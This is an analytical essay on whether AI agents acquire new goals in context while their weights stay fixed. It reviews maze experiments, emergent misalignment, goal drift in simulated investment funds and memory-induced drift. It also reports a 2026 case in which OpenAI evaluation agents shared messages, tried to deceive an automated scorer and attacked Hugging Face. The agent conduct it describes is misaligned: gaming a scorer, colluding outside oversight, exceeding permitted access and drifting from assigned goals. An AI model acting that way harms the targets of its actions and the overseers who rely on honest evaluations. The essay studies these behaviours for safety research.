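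Some training mazes contain a single object behind a long wall, so the agent learns to take long detours. In training mazes with several objects, a wall never adds more than two steps to a route. Choosing between objects when one is behind a long wall is therefore new at test time, although the agent has practised choosing and taking long detours separately. The experiment should use thousands of tasks, because training on too few may not produce an in-context learner, and many training runs, because some may fail even with enough tasks.

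The behavioural measure is the distance at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a circle worth 0.6 is three steps away, for a net reward of 0.45, and a square worth 1 is $d$ steps away. The square is better when

$$1 - 0.05d > 0.45,$$

that is, when $d$ is below 11. The researchers vary $d$ in the tenth episode, after the agent has visited both objects, because exploring no longer has any benefit then.

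The experimenter edits the record so that the circle appears to have given a reward of 0.8. Its net reward becomes 0.65, and the switching distance should fall from 11 steps to 7. That drop would confirm that the agent uses the displayed reward to weigh its options, but a set of learned responses could produce the same shift in familiar mazes.

The internal measure is meant to distinguish between these. Researchers would look for a pattern in the activations that tracks the circle's value, then change the pattern to match a value of 0.8 instead of 0.6, without changing the record. If the agent compares its options using a stored value, the switching distance should again fall to 7, including in mazes with long walls. Random changes of the same size should not have this effect. A positive result would show that the agent compares a few options against a represented objective, which is a very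 small case of the strict definition. It would not show that the agent searches over routes.

It would count against the mesa-optimization reading if changing the circle's stored value shifted the agent's choices in familiar mazes but had no consistent effect in mazes with long walls, even though the agent could still reach every object there. Poor choices in mazes with long walls would not be enough to reject the reading, because an agent might compare values correctly but estimate distance in a straight line. If the square were five cells away in a straight line but 13 steps away by the shortest route, this agent would wrongly expect a net reward of 0.75 instead of 0.35. Changing the circle's stored value should still shift its choices consistently. Failing to find a stored value would not be decisive either, because the network might hold it in a form the method can't detect.

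## Goals that form while the weights stay fixed

In the maze experiment with routes and prices, the agent learns from the record what a circle or a square is worth. A record might also change what an agent is trying to achieve. The weights would stay the same, so comparing them before and after would not reveal the change.

### What can change with the history

A frozen policy is a fixed function of its history, $\pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is everything the system has taken in up to step $t$, including its instructions, its own actions, any rewards and any notes it has read. If the system chooses by comparing outcomes, its score for an action has two parts:

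$$Q(a; h_t) = \sum_x P(x \mid a, h_t)\, U(x; h_t).$$

$P$ is the probability the system assigns to outcome $x$ after action $a$, and $U$ is the value it assigns to that outcome. The history can affect either part. A network need not compute $P$ and $U$ separately, so this division only describes its behaviour until someone finds the two parts inside it.

Suppose a booking agent has to choose between a train that costs $40 and takes five hours and one that costs $60 and takes three. Its instructions tell it to count each hour as $5, so the slow train totals $65 and the fast one $75, and the agent books the slow train because its total is lower. If it counted each hour as $15, the totals would be $115 and $105, and it would book the fast train.

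| What changes | Example | Is it a new goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about which actions pay | The agent reads that the fast train now costs $45, and books it | No |
| The learned value of an intermediate state | The agent finds that one website usually has the lowest fares, and starts every search there | No, if it would leave the site once the fares rose |
| The end being pursued | After a record of fifty fast bookings, the agent acts as if an hour were worth $15, although its instructions still say $5 | Yes |
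| Notes that carry an aim into later runs | The agent saves the note "book the fastest train", and a later run reads it | Only if the note changes the end that the later run pursues |

A system's goal has changed if it ranks the same outcomes differently while knowing just as much about them. Valuing an hour of time more highly would count as a change in goal, but responding to a price cut would not, because the price cut changes the outcomes being ranked.

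Intermediate states are harder to classify, because a learner can go on seeking one after it has stopped being useful. In the corridor example, the estimated value of Middle rose to 0.5 because the next move gave a reward. If that reward disappeared, the estimate would fall to 0.25 after one more visit and 0.125 after two, and the learner might keep returning because its forecast was still out of date. It would have a new goal only if it kept going to Middle while correctly predicting that no reward would follow. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, call it "intrinsification" when a learner adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent one.

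The in-context learners in the lever and corridor examples change their beliefs and their intermediate values. Reward may also change their final goals, depending on whether they treat the displayed number as a target or as evidence.

### From fixed weights to unfixed goals

The safety argument has three steps.

1. What a system does depends on its weights and its context.
2. Learning in context can change what the system pursues, as well as what it believes.
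3. So a check of the weights in short contexts does not settle what the system will pursue later.

The first step is true of any network with a memory, the second is an empirical claim, and the third follows if long contexts can differ from short ones in ways that matter. If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of contexts drawn the same way as the tests, but we have no such bound for contexts drawn differently.

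Research on emergent misalignment shows how such a check can fail. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows from narrow training. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies interventions meant to prevent this, including mixing the bad data with more harmless data. It finds that misbehaviour can return when the test questions contain cues from the original training. The weights had changed before these tests, so no goal formed in context. But a developer who tested only without the cues would have wrongly concluded that the intervention had worked.

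### Misbehaviour picked up from examples

Emergent misalignment can also arise with no change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) credits this finding to Afonin and colleagues (2026), whose prompts contain a series of harmful answers to narrow questions. A model given such a prompt also misbehaves on unrelated questions.

This setup has no reward. The prompts usually repeat a block containing a question and a harmful answer, then end with a new question and a blank for the answer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* points out that such a prompt changes both what the model reads and the role the context suggests for it. A model that continues the pattern would misbehave whether or not it had acquired an aim. The paper therefore holds the harmful text fixed and varies the cues around it, such as whether the text appears as the model's own earlier answers or as a retrieved document.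 As the title indicates, the content alone doesn't account for the effect.

Framing also affects what a model learns from fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment from the original fine-tuning work, in which most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. In both fine-tuning and in-context learning, the model seems to generalize from an impression of what kind of author would write such a thing. That impression could amount to a new goal if it guides choices across many situations, but answers to separate questions are weak evidence of one. Better evidence would come from an agent that has to pursue something over many steps.

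### Agents that drift from their instructions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, to tell the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required different stocks. The agent then received news articles and emails that pressured it to pursue the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch.

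The main drift score compares each run with one that has no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, with a prompt that only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt, which told the agent to ignore the competing goal completely, reduced drift significantly in every case.

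In a second experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of profit-seeking, even with no outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in the investments it made across 240 runs, with and without pressure, though it sometimes failed to sell old ones. But when Arike and colleagues had it continue from a record that GPT-4o mini had produced, it made some wrong investments. A check based on the 240 runs would have missed this, because the model had written its own record in all of them. The effect was small, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

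Arike and colleagues also tested why drift grows with the length of the record. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one meaningless message of the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own past messages with random text, drift increased with the number of such messages. They take this as suggestive evidence that the agents copy patterns in their record.

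The second result also shows that an agent can get a high drift score without adopting a new goal. An agent that copies random text can't buy any stocks, so it gets the worst possible score without pursuing anything. The agents' own statements are better evidence of a changed goal. When asked at the end of a run what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named one close to the competing goal in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But a model could also answer by inferring a goal from its past trades.

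### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the investment task with models from 2025. Under pressure alone, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters. In a further test, the newer models took over for ten quarters after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30, and several continued to pursue the wrong goal.

Two other tests help to separate imitation from obedience. In one, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions while leaving its record in place. In the other, the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message asked for low emissions. Three of the models behaved quite differently:

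| Model | After taking over a drifted record | After its own goal was rewritten | When the user contradicted the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal | Followed the system prompt in every run |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than most models |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal | Usually followed the user |

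Imitation explains Qwen's drift better than obedience to the wrong instruction does. Qwen was relatively good at putting the system prompt first, so under the second explanation it should have been one of the steadier models, but it continued both the other agent's trades and its own. Gemini doesn't fit either explanation neatly, since it continued another agent's drift but abandoned its own earlier goal as soon as the prompt changed.

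Not all of this drift is a change of goal. Menon and colleagues score the whole portfolio, so an agent with 30% of its money in the wrong stocks scores 0.3 even if it bought them all before the goal changed. In the longest test where the goal switched after a takeover, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agents to use the whole budget, but it seems more like carelessness than a change of goal.

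The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents were instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to go by medical need. Most models recovered after taking over a drifted record, with Qwen the main exception. Drift means departure from an instruction, so an agent that drifted in this task would have treated the sickest patients first.

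The role of reward in these experiments is uncertain. Once an agent had drifted, both groups could show it messages praising the new direction, the closest thing in the context to a reward. Praise can't be necessary for drift, because GPT-4o mini drifted in Arike and colleagues' test without any outside messages. Drift was stronger with such messages, but they mixed praise with criticism and argument. A cleaner test would give every agent the same record of trades and change only whether praise, criticism or nothing followed each one. Reward made little difference in Kwon and colleagues' programming experiments, which had a similar design.

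So the evidence supports the second step of the argument for imitation, at least in some models. It doesn't yet show that reward in the context gives a language agent a new final goal.

### Notes that outlast a run

An agent with persistent memory saves notes outside its context and reads them in later runs. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or frugality, affect unrelated actions. For instance, a note that someone likes to save money might lead an agent to order fewer backup copies of a company's records.

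A benchmark of 105 scenarios in seven professional fields measures how often the settings an agent chooses for its tools get worse. With neutral notes, the rate was between 0.05 and 0.12. With notes about preferences, it was between 0.38 and 0.83, and all eight models were affected. Neither prompt instructions nor filtering notes for relevance fully solved the problem.

This is like the booking agent that starts to count an hour as $15. The agent still does its assigned task and weighs cost, speed or risk differently because of something it read. But it may have no new goal of its own and only believe, wrongly, that the user would want the same trade-off everywhere. Researchers could test this by stating the right trade-off for the present task and seeing whether the effect disappears. Instructions in the prompt only partly work, which suggests that a mistaken belief isn't the whole explanation.

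Repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that keeps summarizing its own summaries. "Slightly prefers shorter trips" might become "prefers fast travel" and then "always book the fastest train". Each summary leaves out a qualification, and no later run can recover it from the notes alone.

Memory can also damage an agent's skills without affecting its aims. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that kept rewriting their lessons could get worse even at the problems the lessons came from. Stopping them from overwriting old entries improved the result by 6.8 over the default, and also hiding those entries while they wrote new ones improved it by 26.8. The agents drew bad lessons, but there is no sign that their aims changed.

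Notes can also keep an agent working toward its goal. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that store the overall goal explicitly because agents tend to lose track of it while working on the next step. Whether memory stabilizes or shifts a goal therefore depends on what the agent writes down and whether anyone else can write to that memory.

### How an aim spread among OpenAI's agents

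In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts, which include their written reasoning (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

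Most of what spread among the agents was the intermediate aim of finding out how to deceive an automated scorer. They wanted to pass their tasks, and they believed that this scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. That belief sustained the shared project for days, though METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

METR used AI agents to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons. 97 hoped to get access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’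 behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Agents passed the project on through messages. The agent that started the main message board sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could take over. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others, some of which passed it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or indirectly. The notes worked like a memory file, except that a different agent read them. They supplied the belief about the scorer and a list of projects that followed from it, while the newcomer's own prompt already supplied the aim of passing the task.

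The best candidates for having formed a new final goal are the agents that gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail. One that still had a large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Having already seen an answer obtained by cheating, this agent thought the scorer would reject it anyway.

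That belief makes the sacrifice less revealing. Suppose an agent gives itself a 2% chance of passing and thinks its experiment would produce 0.3 extra passes among the others on average. It should go ahead if it values another agent's pass at more than $0.02/0.3$, or about a fifteenth, of its own. If it had a 50% chance of passing, it would have to value another's pass at about 1.7 times its own. So an agent with little to lose may need only slight concern for others, which it might have had from the start. Sacrifices by agents that expected to pass would be much stronger evidence.

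METR notes that the agents may also have taken requests on the board as instructions, and that one researcher said they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. But one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part, and another called off a risky experiment because it might spoil its own result. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the case can't show how much the context added to what training had already produced. It does show that many agents took up a project that none of their prompts had assigned, most of them because it seemed useful for a goal they already had.

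METR also cautions that it relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

### Objections

One objection is that no goal ever changes. On this view, the booking agent always had one conditional goal, which was to count an hour as $5, or as $15 after a record of fifty fast bookings. Since the policy is a fixed function of its history, such a description always exists, and anyone who knew the whole function could predict every apparent change.

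A system with fixed weights can be described as having one conditional goal throughout, so "new" describes its behaviour during a run and not its weights. But the complete conditional goal would have to cover every possible history, and a check covers only some of them. A conditional description is useful when it is short enough to predict behaviour in untested cases. A courier who delivers to whatever address is on the label follows a short rule of this kind, so it would be misleading to call each address a new goal. For Qwen, the rule "pursue the assigned goal, except after a record of pursuing another one" is also fairly short and useful to know. Researchers found it by testing the model with long records, which is a reason to include such records in checks.

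A more practical objection is that people can read a context and delete it, which they can't do with a goal stored in the weights. Deleting an agent's whole record and all its notes returns it to its starting state, and researchers can replay its history to find when its behaviour changed.

Reading the record is less helpful when nothing in it looks like a goal. The record that misled Menon and colleagues' models consisted largely of ordinary trades. Reading can also be expensive. METR's investigators had a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, and transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

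An agent in the middle of a long job needs its record, so developers often replace the record with a summary instead of deleting it. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long programming sessions, in which models tend to lose the helpful-assistant manner that training gave them, and found that summarizing did not reliably restore it. Adding a single exchange that demonstrated the right manner did, though this seems to make models more compliant in general rather than correct the drift specifically. The study measured style of behaviour, so the same remedy might not work on an aim. Deletion also has to reach every copy. When a technical reset returned some of OpenAI's agents to an earlier state, the messages they had left on the board remained.

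The most serious objection is that the context only brings out what training put there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers some support. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning reduced broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model without fine-tuning produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases, so the capacity for it was present before fine-tuning. These experiments concern fine-tuning and direct changes to activations, so they don't show that harmful examples in a prompt work through the same directions, though that seems plausible.

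If the objection is right, in-context change of this kind is closer to task location than to learning something new, and training is the place to prevent it. GPT-5.1's steadiness suggests that prevention is possible. But a check made in short contexts would still miss a disposition that appears only after a certain kind of record. Looking inside the model might reveal the disposition sooner, if researchers know which directions to look for.

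The objection is also less convincing for aims with specific content. The lever player's weights contain a rule for using wins and losses, but not the identity of today's good lever. In the same way, a network's weights can contain a readiness to pursue whatever its record seems to call for without containing the specific aim. The weights of OpenAI's agents probably didn't contain a plan to deceive that particular scorer before the agents read about it. Checking the weights could at best have revealed the readiness, because predicting the aim also required knowing what the agents were going to read.
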